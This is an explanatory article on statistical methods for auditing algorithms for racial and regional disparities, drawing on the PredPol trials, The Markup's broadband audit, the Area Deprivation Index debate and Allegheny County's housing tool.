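The auditor compares t with Student's t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. The test weights Los Angeles and Jacksonville equally. It works only if the auditor can estimate the effect in every city and the effect means the same thing in each.

For a single regression, MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap:

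1. Fit the regression and record the t-statistic for Black share.
2. Refit it with the effect of Black share set to zero, and keep the residuals, which are the differences between actual and fitted predictions.
3. Toss a coin for each city. If it lands on tails, reverse the sign of all that city's residuals.
4. Add the residuals to the fitted values from step 2, run the full regression on this artificial dataset, and record its t-statistic.
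5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 9,999 times. The p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics further from zero than the real one.

Each artificial dataset has no true effect but keeps the real city sizes. It also keeps the correlation between neighbours, because residuals from the same city flip sign together.

With one coin flip per city, five cities allow only 32 combinations of heads and tails. In the simplest case, where each city supplies one estimate and all five point the same way, two of the 32 (all heads and all tails) are as extreme as the real data. The two-sided p-value therefore can't be lower than 0.0625, however large the disparities are. Drawing each city's multiplier from six possible values instead of two raises the number of combinations to 7,776.

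The method is also unreliable when an auditor compares only one or two cities that use the software with many that don't. Ordinary clustered tests then produce far too many false positives, while the wild cluster bootstrap usually misses real effects.

### How many cities are enough?

An auditor can work out in advance what an audit of a given number of cities could detect. The table assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level and, as in the noise example, measured log ratios with a standard deviation of 0.5.

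| Cities | Standard error of the average | Smallest average ratio detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting an average ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.112 | 1.39 | 34% |
| 40 | 0.079 | 1.25 | 61% |
| 100 | 0.050 | 1.15 | 95% |

An audit of 20 cities that finds no significant disparity shows very little, because it would miss an average ratio of 1.2 about two times in three.

Measuring each city more precisely can partly make up for having few cities. If the 40 cities had no sampling error, only the true spread of 0.3 would remain, and the smallest detectable ratio would be 1.15, the same as with 100 noisy cities. But extra months of predictions may not help much where the sampling error comes from a small number of block groups, as in Decatur, which would still have only 20.

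An auditor who records only whether each city's ratio is above 1.0 loses information, because a city at 1.01 counts as much as one at 3.0. With 40 cities and a true average ratio of 1.2, this auditor would detect the disparity about 40% of the time, compared with 61% using the ratios themselves.

Comparing two kinds of city is harder still. With 20 southern and 20 northern cities, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the typical ratio in one region were about 1.6 times that in the other. An audit of this size would therefore give little evidence about whether a product behaves worse in some regions.

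### A test for every group in every city

The PredPol auditors calculated 304 correlations, one for each of four racial groups and four income bands in each of 38 jurisdictions. If they had tested each one at the 5% level, about 15 would have come out significant even if the software had ignored race and income everywhere. A reporter could have used those chance results to write a local story in many of the 38 places.

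The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real disparities. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, and aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the results it flags. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its position in the list × 0.05 ÷ the number of tests, and flags that result and all those before it.

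Suppose an auditor tests one group in 38 cities, and the five smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.002, 0.003, 0.02 and 0.03. The Bonferroni correction uses a limit of 0.05 ÷ 38, or 0.0013, for every city, so it flags one. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the five p-values, in order, with limits of 0.0013, 0.0026, 0.0039, 0.0053 and 0.0066, so it flags three. Uncorrected tests at the 0.05 level would flag all five.

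The simple version of the procedure assumes that the tests are independent or tend to agree. Tests of several racial groups in one city may not meet this assumption, because a block group with a higher Black share must have a lower share of another group. An auditor can instead record the strongest result across all groups and cities in each shuffle, as the spatial scan does, and count a real result only if it beats the strongest result in 95% of the shuffles. Lettich and colleagues use a similar approach to search many overlapping patterns of daily movement with a single test. Jafta and colleagues also point to a method by Cherian and Candès, which uses the bootstrap to bound the disparities of many groups at once.

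These corrections don't account for choices the auditor made during the analysis, such as whether to call the top 5% or the top 10% of block groups "most targeted". The PredPol auditors added their correlations and ten-bin comparison partly to avoid accusations of cherry-picking. A stronger safeguard is to name one main measure and one main comparison before looking at the allocations.

An audit also doesn't need a conclusive result for every city. *B-Fair* (2026) describes an audit of insurance premiums in Chicago that measured a disparity of 0.0037, just under a permutation threshold of 0.00372, with a p-value of 0.068. That estimate is inconclusive on its own. If 30 other cities had produced similar near misses, their average would be strong evidence of disparity, although an auditor who tested each city separately would have reported no disparity in any of them.

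## How can regional differences be separated from unequal treatment?

Pooling cities can create a disparity even if each city treats its own residents alike, as in the example of Eastport and Weston. An auditor can measure how much of a pooled gap arises this way. Suppose two more invented cities, Alder and Birch, have 10,000 residents each, all in group A or group B. Alder is 80% group A and sends 60 repair visits per 1,000 people to every neighbourhood. Birch is 20% group A and sends 20 per 1,000. Across both cities, group A's exposure rate is (8,000 × 60 + 2,000 × 20) ÷ 10,000, or 52 visits per 1,000, and group B's is 28. Group A's rate is 1.86 times group B's only because most of its members live in Alder.

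### Within cities and between them

The gap of 24 visits splits exactly into a part that arises within cities and a part that arises between them. In each city, let a and b be the exposure rates of groups A and B, u the share of all group A members who live there, and v the share of all group B members. Then:

- within-city part = Σ (a − b) × (u + v) ÷ 2
- between-city part = Σ (u − v) × (a + b) ÷ 2

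In all three versions below, Alder averages 60 visits per 1,000 people and Birch averages 20. Only the split between the groups changes.

| Version | Alder, A and B | Birch, A and B | Both cities, A and B | Pooled ratio | Within-city part | Between-city part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 60 and 60 | 20 and 20 | 52 and 28 | 1.86 | 0 | 24 |
| Group A favoured | 62 and 52 | 28 and 18 | 55.2 and 24.8 | 2.23 | 10 | 20.4 |
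| Group B favoured | 55 and 80 | 4 and 24 | 44.8 and 35.2 | 1.27 | −22.5 | 32.1 |

In the last version, group A gets fewer visits than group B in each city but 27% more when the cities are pooled. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The within-city part measures whether a city treats groups of its residents differently, and the between-city part measures whether one group tends to live in the cities that get more. If a company or state agency serves both cities, leaving out the between-city part would excuse the decision being audited.

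The Markup's internet audit found that 99% of Verizon's offers in Baltimore were for slow service, while 99% of its basic offers in New York were for at least 200 megabits per second (Mbps). Neither city had enough variation to compare neighbourhoods, so the reporters dropped both from their analysis of Verizon. That was reasonable because they were studying gaps within cities, but it means their counts leave out one of the widest differences in the data.

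### What differs from region to region

Several regional differences can create a disparity or hide one. Segregation is the most general, because the same rule produces a larger gap between groups where they live further apart. Older cities have more old pipes and buildings, so they need more repairs and inspections. Prices also differ, so an income that is comfortable in one city may not cover the rent in another. State laws can limit what a city spends or which records its agencies may use. Cities also adopt software at different times and set it up differently. For example, four of PredPol's clients chose to forecast drug crimes.

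Neighbourhoods in the same city share state law, the general level of prices and the date the city adopted the algorithm, so comparing them removes most of the effect of these factors. Housing age and population density vary from street to street, so an auditor has to measure them.

### City fixed effects

The standard way to compare neighbourhoods only with others in the same city is a regression with city fixed effects:

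visits in a neighbourhood = the city's own baseline + β × group A's share of residents + error

This is equivalent to subtracting each city's average from its neighbourhoods' figures and analysing what remains. In the equal-treatment version of Alder and Birch, every neighbourhood gets exactly its city's average number of visits, so β is zero.

Fixed effects discard the between-city part of the gap, so they are unsuitable for auditing a state grant that officials divide among cities. They also weight each city by its number of neighbourhoods multiplied by the variance of group A's share across them. Suppose two cities have the same number of neighbourhoods, and the standard deviation of group A's share is 25 points in one and 5 in the other. The more segregated city then counts 25 times as much. If β is 10 in that city and 40 in the other, the regression estimate is about 11, although their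 average is 25.

Survey error also shrinks the measured β more after city averages are subtracted. Suppose city averages and neighbourhoods' differences from those averages each have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the census error has a standard deviation of 8. The measured β is the true one multiplied by the reliability of the group shares, which is 450 ÷ 514, or 0.88, across all the data and 225 ÷ 289, or 0.78, within cities. A true β of 10 would therefore appear as 8.8 without fixed effects and 7.8 with them. A small fall of this kind may come from survey error rather than regional differences.

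### Matching similar areas

An auditor can pair each mostly Black neighbourhood with a mostly white one that is similar in density, housing age and poverty, and compare the two. Matching is easy to explain to the public, and it doesn't require the effect of poverty or density to be linear. But it leaves out every neighbourhood that has no close match.

Suppose a city has 100 mostly Black block groups, 70 of them poor, and 100 mostly white ones, 5 of them poor. Matching on poverty without using any area twice gives 5 poor pairs and 30 non-poor pairs. The audit then leaves out 65 poor Black block groups, which may be the areas residents worry about most. Reusing white areas would keep all 70 poor Black areas in the audit, but half a dozen unusual patrols in the 5 poor white block groups could then change the result. A regression has the same shortage of comparable areas, but it is harder to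 see because the model extrapolates to combinations of race and poverty that hardly exist in the city.

### Too few controls and too many

A regression that leaves out a confounder attributes its effect to race. This is omitted-variable bias, and in the simplest case its size is:

bias = effect of the missing factor on visits × difference in that factor between the groups' areas

Suppose every extra decade of a street's age brings 5 more visits per 1,000 people, and streets in group A's areas are 20 years older than those in group B's. An audit that ignores age will find that group A's areas get 10 more visits per 1,000 people, even if the city treats streets of the same age alike. If group A's streets were newer, ignoring age could hide an advantage for group A.

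Controlling for every available variable can hide discrimination, because some of those variables may be part of it. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, call this included-variable bias. They illustrate it with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a Supreme Court case about a company that would not promote workers without a high school diploma. The Court held that the rule was unlawful because the diploma had little to do with doing the job.

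In a simplified example, a company never promotes employees without a diploma, and those with one have a chance of promotion that rises with experience from 0 to 100%. Black and white employees have the same experience. If 30% of Black employees and 70% of white employees have diplomas, their promotion rates are 15% and 35%. A regression that adjusts only for experience gives this 20-point gap, while one that also adjusts for diplomas gives a gap of zero, because the company treats Black and white workers with diplomas identically. The second regression correctly shows that the company did not consider race, but it is the wrong test for disparate impact because it adjusts for the diploma requirement, which is what the workers were complaining about.

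Audits of allocation algorithms can hide unequal treatment by controlling for variables that reflect it. If a fire department's software gives extra weight to past fines, and inspectors used to fine landlords in Black areas more readily, an audit that controls for past fines will hide the effect of that bias.

Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression to avoid both errors. The auditor uses all the available data to estimate the quantity that justifies the decision, such as the chance that an inspection would find a fault, then compares how groups with the same estimated chance are treated, with no other controls. Past fines count only as far as they help to predict faults. This works for decisions with a clear, measurable purpose, so it suits fire inspections better than parks. The auditor also sees faults only in inspected buildings, so the estimates for other buildings assume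 that similar buildings have similar faults.

### Internet offers in 38 cities

The Markup's internet audit shows how much the choice of controls can matter. It covered AT&T, Verizon, CenturyLink and EarthLink, each of which charged the same price for very different speeds. AT&T's basic plan cost $55 a month whether the address got 0.768 Mbps or 300 Mbps, so some customers would have paid nearly 400 times as much per megabit as others.

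Between April and October 2022 the reporters' programs sampled 10% of the known addresses in every block group and recorded the cheapest plan offered at each. The reporters classed speeds below 25 Mbps, then the federal threshold for broadband, as slow. The pages automatically show what the company's lines can deliver at an address. The audit therefore tests where companies chose to upgrade their networks over many years.

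The reporters compared neighbourhoods using 848,618 offers in 38 cities. They sorted each city's addresses into quartiles by their block group's median income, and again by its share of White residents. In 22 cities they also used maps that a federal agency drew in the 1930s to grade neighbourhoods for mortgage lending. Lenders often refused loans in the areas marked "hazardous", a practice now known as redlining.

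Some gaps were very wide. In Oklahoma City, AT&T offered slow service to 53% of addresses in the poorest quarter and 7% in the richest. It also offered slow service to 51% of addresses in the least White quarter and 11% in the most White. In Las Vegas, CenturyLink offered slow service to 71% of addresses in the least White quarter and 40% in the most White. In Kansas City, Missouri, AT&T offered slow service to 68% of addresses in redlined areas and 12% in areas with the two best grades.

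The companies attributed such gaps to ordinary business reasons, so the reporters fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, for each combination of city and provider. Because each city had its own model, differences between cities could not affect the results. Each model adjusted for three factors:

- population density
- the number of competing wired providers
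- the share of households that already subscribed to broadband, known as the adoption rate

The table shows the share of cities where slow offers were at least five percentage points more common in the disadvantaged areas:

| Areas compared | Cities tested | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest and richest quarters | 38 | 92% | 68% |
| Least White and most White quarters | 32 | 66% | 31% |
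| Redlined and best-graded areas | 22 | 100% | 59% |

A city with two providers had two chances to show a gap. If each combination of city and provider is counted separately, 83% show a gap by income before adjustment and 69% after. For race, the shares are 52% and 28%.

The effect of adjustment varied by city. In Omaha, CenturyLink's racial gap fell by more than 31 points to almost nothing, with differences in competition explaining most of the drop. AT&T's racial gaps in Atlanta and Chicago barely changed. In Charleston, South Carolina, AT&T's gap reversed once the model included adoption. Verizon's income gap in Virginia Beach grew after adjustment, so the business factors had masked part of it.

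The reporters put income, race and redlining into separate models, so their racial results do not adjust for income. Adding income would probably have reduced the racial gaps in some cities. Whether an audit should adjust for income depends on its purpose. The adjustment belongs in a test of whether a company treats equally poor Black and white areas alike. In a test of disparate impact, it could hide the effect of a policy of upgrading rich areas, which may be the neutral-looking rule that needs a justification.

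The audit also measures slow service as a share of offers, which leaves out addresses that got no offer. AT&T did not serve 19% of the addresses tested, and 51% of those in New Orleans. Suppose a provider offers service to 50 of 100 homes in one area, 10 of them at slow speeds, and to all 100 homes in another, 25 of them at slow speeds. Slow offers make up 20% of the total in the first area and 25% in the second, so the first looks better, even though 60 of its homes cannot get fast service from the provider, compared with 25 in the second. An auditor could instead count every address without fast service, though some of the unserved homes will have a different provider.

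### Is broadband adoption a fair control?

In about 45% of city-provider combinations, removing adoption from the model changed the racial gaps more than removing any other single factor. The racial result therefore depends heavily on whether adoption belongs in the model.

AT&T argued that an audit should account for adoption, the share of households that subscribe. A company recovers the cost of fibre from subscribers, so it has a reason to build where more households will sign up. But the decision being audited can also affect adoption, because fewer people will pay $55 a month for a connection that is too slow for a video call. Controlling for adoption would then hide part of the disparity.

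Suppose a company upgraded 90 of 100 white neighbourhoods and 50 of 100 Black ones, and race alone caused the difference. Later, adoption is high in 90% of neighbourhoods with fast service and 10% of those with slow service.

| Neighbourhoods | Black neighbourhoods with slow service | White neighbourhoods with slow service |
|---|---|---|
| High adoption | 5 of 50 (10%) | 1 of 82 (1%) |
| Low adoption | 45 of 50 (90%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
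| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

The true gap is 40 points. Adjusting for adoption means weighting each of the two rows by its total number of neighbourhoods, 132 and 68. The adjusted rates are 37% and 18%, which reduces the gap to 19 points. The audit therefore misses over half the disparity, even though adoption had no influence on the company's choices in this example.

The effect is probably weaker than this. The audit's adoption figures come from the American Community Survey, which counts subscriptions to any provider, so slow AT&T lines need not keep adoption low where a cable company offers fast service. Some households also go without broadband because they cannot afford it at any speed, which is a genuine difference in demand.

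Competition has a similar weakness, since rival companies may have avoided the same neighbourhoods for the same reasons. Density is a much safer control because internet companies have little influence on it. A sensible main model would control for density but not adoption or competition, and the auditor would also publish results from a model with all three. Adoption before the company began upgrading would be a better control than adoption in 2019, though it would still reflect earlier differences in service.

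The 31% figure for race therefore probably understates how many cities had a disparity that density alone could not explain. But it could be too high if the analysis omits an important cost, such as the length and condition of the old telephone lines. Either way, a good business reason would be an argument that the disparity was justified, not that it did not exist.

The companies' other replies explained less of the pattern. According to The Markup's *See the Neighborhoods Internet Providers Excluded from Fast Internet*, the companies denied deliberately giving marginalised areas worse deals, but did not dispute that they charged the same price for very different speeds. AT&T objected that the audit ignored its low-cost plans and a federal subsidy of $30 a month. These made service cheaper for households that signed up, but did not make the lines faster. An industry group said that old networks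 can cost more to run than fibre. That may explain the price of slow service, but not why slow service was more common in poor areas.

### A deprivation index that mostly measures house prices

The internet audit ranked incomes within each city, so the auditors did not have to decide whether $50,000 means the same in Seattle as in Wichita. Auditors who compare areas across the country must make that judgement, and may turn to a ready-made measure such as the Area Deprivation Index (ADI). The University of Wisconsin's version, published in its Neighborhood Atlas, ranks block groups from 1 to 100 using 17 census measures, including poverty, education, unemployment and housing costs. A Medicare programme also used the index to allocate money, giving larger advance payments to groups of doctors and hospitals with more patients in block groups ranked 85 or above.

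The index multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results. Gopal Singh calculated the weights for a 2003 paper using standardised measures, which show how many standard deviations each value is above or below its average. The Neighborhood Atlas applied the same weights to the raw figures, with percentages as numbers between 0 and 1 and home values in dollars.

Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, rebuilt the index to see how much the lack of standardisation affected it. A block group where 41% of people live below 150% of the poverty line gets 0.1037 × 0.41, or 0.04 points, for that measure. A median home value of $96,800 contributes −0.0688 × 96,800, or about −6,660. Raising the share of people in poverty from zero to 100% therefore changes the score by as much as lowering the median home value by about $1.50. Home value and income together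 made up about 99% of the score. Petterson's reconstruction had a correlation above 0.9999 with the published ranks, but only 0.72 with a standardised version.

The error makes poor areas of expensive cities look well off. These are the shares of block groups that ranked 85 or above:

| Place | Published method | Standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | 0% | 16% |
| California | 1.5% | 16.0% |
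| Ohio | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Kansas | 30% | 13.2% |

If an auditor used the published index to judge whether a national programme sent enough help to deprived areas, almost any help for Washington would look excessive, and Kansas could seem to get too little. City fixed effects would not solve this, because the index also follows home values within Washington, with a correlation of −0.97. Median home values cover only owner-occupied homes, so a few expensive houses can make a poor area where nearly everyone rents look much less deprived.

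The problem came to light in New York State, where Edward Hannan and colleagues noticed that areas with high poverty and unemployment but expensive homes had very low deprivation scores, according to UAlbany's *Study Suggests Common Tool for Measuring Socioeconomic Disparities May be Flawed*. The index's makers defended it in the Center for Health Disparities Research's *The Area Deprivation Index Is The Most Scientifically Validated Social Exposome Tool*, which cites nearly 1,500 peer-reviewed publications linking it to health outcomes. Petterson replied that almost any reasonable measure of deprivation would show such links. That is a strong reply because home values and income also predict health, so the studies cannot show that the other 15 measures contribute anything.

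In *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices*, Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf (2026) built a corrected index and found that 26.2% of block groups moved by at least 20 places out of 100. They also updated the weights and some definitions, so the raw dollar values do not account for all the movement. The published index ranked rural block groups about 6 places too high on average. The average error for urban block groups was almost zero, which suggests that the understatement is concentrated in expensive cities and cancels out elsewhere. Urban areas of New York State fared worst relative to rural ones.

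The corrected index predicted life expectancy clearly better only in tracts where the two indices differed by 20 places or more. In those tracts, it explained about 6 percentage points more of the variation. This improvement is modest for health research, but a payment rule with a cut-off at 85 can exclude a neighbourhood completely.

The argument over standardisation now seems largely settled. Researchers interviewed in the University of Michigan School of Public Health's *How measures of community need misread rural and urban areas* found that standardising the index cut its disagreement with another widely used measure from 13.1% to 3.0%. They said the federal Medicare agency (CMS) had switched to a standardised alternative for payments, but many local agencies and researchers still used the old index. The replacement, described in CMS's *Community Deprivation Index (CDI) Calculation Specifications*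 (2025), combines 18 census measures.

Standardising does not remove every regional difference. In Petterson's standardised version, home values, rents and mortgages still make up about 17% of the score at the 85th percentile, and high rents still count as a sign of advantage, though they may be a burden for a poor tenant in an expensive city. The Michigan researchers also point out that having no car can mean isolation in the countryside but may matter little in a city with good public transport. An auditor who relies on any single index should therefore repeat the analysis with a simpler measure, such as the poverty rate, and check whether the disparity remains.

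### Confounders that follow the map

Even within one city, an unmeasured factor may follow the same geographic pattern as race. This problem, called spatial confounding, makes an estimate wrong, and a wider margin of error does not correct it. Spatial clustering is a different problem, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

Suppose four neighbourhoods lie in a row from west to east. Group A makes up 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their residents, and the neighbourhoods get 40, 30, 20 and 10 visits per 1,000. If street age also rises steadily towards the west, it fits the visits exactly as well as group A's share does, so no regression on these figures can separate the two.

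Now suppose the shares are 80%, 40%, 60% and 20%, and the visits are 40, 20, 30 and 10. Subtracting the best straight-line trend from each leaves differences of 6, −18, 18 and −6 points in group A's share and 3, −9, 9 and −3 in visits. Visits still follow group A's share after the west-to-east trend is removed, which is better evidence that the two are connected. A missing factor could still explain this, but only if it rises and falls in the same places.

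Auditors can apply this idea to a real map by adding a smooth surface to the regression, which absorbs any factor that changes gradually across the city. Like the filtering that Majumdar and colleagues used, the surface can also absorb real discrimination. In a city with one large Black area and one large white area, it could absorb most of the discrimination.

*B-Fair* adjusts for regional differences at the level of individuals. It models characteristics such as income as a surface that varies smoothly across the map plus a personal remainder, subtracts the surface, and treats people with similar remainders as comparable. Someone who earns $30,000 where the surface is at $25,000 is therefore comparable to someone who earns $80,000 where it is at $75,000. This makes sense if the auditor regards the advantages of a rich area as unearned, but a lender could reasonably object that the two cannot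 afford the same loan. An auditor should report the disparity with and without subtracting the surface, because a large difference means that the conclusion depends on what the regional pattern represents.

### How strong would a missing factor have to be?

No auditor can measure every confounder. Sensitivity analysis works out how strong a missing one would need to be to change the result. A method that Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published in 2020 needs only two figures from an ordinary regression, the t-statistic for the group's share and the degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of observations minus the number of variables):

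- f = size of the t-statistic ÷ √(degrees of freedom)
- robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Suppose an audit finds that, after adjustment, all-Black areas get 8 more patrols per 1,000 people than areas with no Black residents. The standard error is 2, so the t-statistic is 4. With 400 degrees of freedom, f is 0.2 and the robustness value is 18%. A missing factor could reduce the disparity to zero if it explained 18% of the variation that the regression leaves unexplained in both the Black share and patrols, but not if it explained less than 18% of both.

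The auditor can also test a weaker confounder. If R₁ is the share of the leftover variation in patrols that the missing factor explains, and R₂ is the share for the Black population, then:

largest bias = standard error × √(degrees of freedom × R₁ × R₂ ÷ (1 − R₂))

If a missing factor explained 5% of each, the bias would be at most 2.1, so the disparity could fall from 8 to 5.9. To judge whether 5% is plausible, the auditor can calculate how much a measured factor, such as housing age, explains. If housing age explains 2%, a missing factor would have to explain far more than that to remove the disparity.

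The results of a large audit can be statistically significant but still sensitive to confounding. With a t-statistic of 4 and 10,000 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is only 3.9%. Adding block groups makes chance a less likely explanation, but it also means that a weaker confounder could produce the same t-statistic.

The internet audit's models fitted the offers only slightly better than models with no variables. The median improvement on a standard measure of fit was 6% for income, 7% for race and 11% for redlining. This leaves plenty of room for missing factors, but it doesn't show that any of them distorted the gaps, because a missing factor affects a gap only if it also differs between the areas compared. A sensitivity analysis for each city would have shown which gaps were most robust to missing factors.

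This method cannot detect a control that does not belong, so the auditor still has to rerun the analysis without contested controls such as adoption. Jung and colleagues offer a different check for risk-adjusted regression, in which the auditor assumes that the estimates of need are wrong by some average amount and computes the largest and smallest disparity this would allow. Inspection findings narrow the range, because the true averages in the inspected places must agree with them.

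Small errors in estimated need can make differences in actual need look like unequal treatment. Suppose a city makes half a visit per problem, and group A gets 10 more visits per 1,000 people than group B at the same estimated need. Need would explain the gap if group A actually had 20 more problems per 1,000 people than group B. If the groups are the same size, an average error of 10 problems per 1,000 people could hide that difference, provided every error underestimated A's need or overestimated B's. That is an error of only 10% if the average need is 100 problems per 1,000. In New York, residents of Queens took about twice as long as those of Manhattan to report the same kind of tree problem, so an auditor who estimated need from complaints could easily make an error of that size.

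## Did the algorithm cause the disparity?

A gap that remains after every adjustment shows only that the algorithm's output is unequal. To say that the algorithm caused the gap, an auditor needs to know what would have happened without it. Suppose software sends 30 patrols per 1,000 residents to a city's Black neighbourhoods and 20 to its white ones, a ratio of 1.5. The software reduced the disparity if police analysts would have sent 36 and 20, but increased it if they would have sent 24 and 20. An audit of the output alone would find a ratio of 1.5 in both cases.

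Residents face a disparity ratio of 1.5 whether the software widened or narrowed the gap, and the city may have to justify that ratio regardless of its earlier practice. Comparing outcomes with and without the software matters most for choosing a remedy, because dropping the software would help if it had widened the gap and do harm if it had narrowed it. Nobody can observe the same city on the same day both with and without the software, so researchers use a substitute, such as random assignment, the earlier practice, or another model run on the same data.

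### Random assignment in Los Angeles

Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles police tested the algorithm behind PredPol. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had no other duties. The map was selected at random from two, one with boxes chosen by the algorithm and the other with boxes chosen by a police analyst, and the officers did not know which they had. Days with the algorithm's map should therefore be similar to the other days except for the map.

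*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on analyst days and algorithm days. In the Southwest division, 66% of the people arrested on analyst days were Black, against 67% on algorithm days. In Foothill, 69% were Latino on both. Across the three divisions, the racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly (p = 0.70).

Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled. These are the totals for the three divisions, adjusted for an unequal number of days in one of them:

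| People arrested inside the boxes | Analysts' boxes | Algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 | 182 |
| Latino | 67 | 112 |
| White | 20 | 32 |

Brantingham and colleagues attributed the increase to higher crime in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per reported crime were similar under both kinds of map in two divisions, and lower under the algorithm in Foothill (8.5% against 14.9%). Total arrests in the divisions hardly changed, so the algorithm seems to have moved arrests into its boxes rather than increased the total.

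Equal proportions are limited evidence of equal treatment. The boxes accounted for only 3% of the divisions' arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days, so a change in who was arrested there would barely affect the division-wide figures. The comparison inside the boxes uses few arrests. In Southwest, the Black share rose from 70% to 76%, and the 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 17. Also, if arrests of every group double, the proportions stay the same but the gap in the number of arrests doubles, which matters to the people who live in the boxes.

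The trial also compared the algorithm only with analysts. If the analysts' maps already sent too many officers to Black areas and the algorithm did the same, the trial would not detect it. Brantingham and colleagues accepted that they could not tell whether arrests were biased under both methods, or whether officers made more stops that did not end in arrest. Switching maps daily also hides slow effects, because records from algorithm days and analyst days go into the same database. The published version of the paper discloses that Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, which is a reason to want an independent replication, though the random assignment and published counts make the results easy to check.

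By contrast, *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 2021 study by Jabri found such systems reduced serious crime but had disproportionate racial effects on arrests for both violent and lower-level offences.

### Before and after in Pittsburgh

Few agencies will choose by lottery which system to use, so researchers more often compare outcomes before and after a change. In 2020 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced the VI-SPDAT, the questionnaire it used to decide which homeless people to help first. The VI-SPDAT took 45 minutes and asked about topics such as drug use and mental health. The new Allegheny Housing Assessment uses county records to predict whether, within a year, a person will go to jail, enter hospital for a mental health or addiction crisis, or visit an emergency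 room at least four times.

Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, studied 6,542 assessments of single adults between January 2018 and March 2022. The old questionnaire had given white clients higher scores on average (8.4 against 7.5 for Black clients, out of 16). The new tool gave Black clients slightly higher ones (7.1 against 6.6, out of 10), so the gap in service should have shrunk. It did not. The table shows the share of assessments that led to enrolment with a housing provider:

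| Period | Black clients | White clients | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 14.5% | 17.6% | 3.1 points | 0.82 |
| After | 19.5% | 23.3% | 3.8 points | 0.84 |

The tool influenced decisions about who got help. To check whether staff had ignored the new score, Cheng and colleagues calculated it retrospectively for people assessed before the tool existed. After adjusting for eligibility, they found that the score had no significant association with who got help before the tool was introduced and a strong one afterwards.

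The remaining gap came mainly from a backup questionnaire for people with too little data in the county's files. White clients were about twice as likely as Black clients to take it (24.5% against 11.8%), largely because the county had less data on white clients. Staff use the higher of the two scores, so the backup can raise a client's priority but never lower it. Among those who took it, 30.0% of white clients and 15.4% of Black clients enrolled with a provider, while Black and white clients prioritised by the main tool enrolled at similar rates. An audit of the main algorithm alone would have missed this difference. However, only 399 assessments used the backup, and part of the difference may reflect eligibility rules, such as those for chronic homelessness.

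A before-and-after study cannot by itself separate the effect of the new tool from other changes in the same period. The pandemic began in the same year and affected both housing policy and who sought help. A stronger design would subtract the change in a similar county that kept the old questionnaire. If the gap there had widened by 3 points, Allegheny's increase of 0.7 would suggest that the new tool had helped. The numbers are also small, so the 0.7 has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The data are therefore compatible with the tool having closed the gap or doubled it.

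### Re-running the model on Oakland's records

Outsiders who cannot change what an agency does can still run its algorithm on past data. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on Oakland's drug-crime records and compared its output with an estimate of where people used drugs. They built the estimate from a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's demographics.

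Police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, although estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. The algorithm, run for every day of 2011, would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white ones and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. The study compares this with an allocation that follows drug use, so it shows that the software would have reproduced a bias in the records, but not that the police would have done better without it.

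*FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), written by Lum and published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), answers several objections. Some critics said that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors. Others said that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Four of its clients did use it for that. Lum explained that the study used drug crime because public health surveys offered a more representative comparison for police records, and that the argument applied to any skewed records. Even so, the twofold gap may not carry over to burglary, because police learn of most burglaries from victims.

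### Patrols produce records, and records produce patrols

Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. They added these crimes to the data, and the algorithm became steadily more confident that most crime was in the places it had already targeted. This is a feedback loop:

1. The algorithm sends officers to the area with the most recorded crime.
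2. The officers find and record crimes there that nobody would otherwise have recorded.
3. The new records raise the area's predicted crime.
4. The algorithm sends officers back, while areas without patrols add no such records.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback loop as an urn holding balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Every day someone draws a ball at random, and an officer patrols the neighbourhood it represents. The ball goes back, along with another of the same colour if the officer found a crime.

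If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball for each, every long-run split of patrols is equally likely. The algorithm could therefore end up sending 90% of patrols to one neighbourhood. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, all patrols eventually go to the neighbourhood with 11%. This happens even though officers in the model find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

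Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the data whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose neighbourhood A has a crime rate of 10% and neighbourhood B has 20%, so A should get a third of the patrols. If w is the weight of police-discovered crimes in the data, patrols settle at the point where A's share of patrols, s, equals its share of the records:

s = (0.1ws + 0.1(1 − w)) ÷ (0.1ws + 0.2w(1 − s) + 0.3(1 − w))

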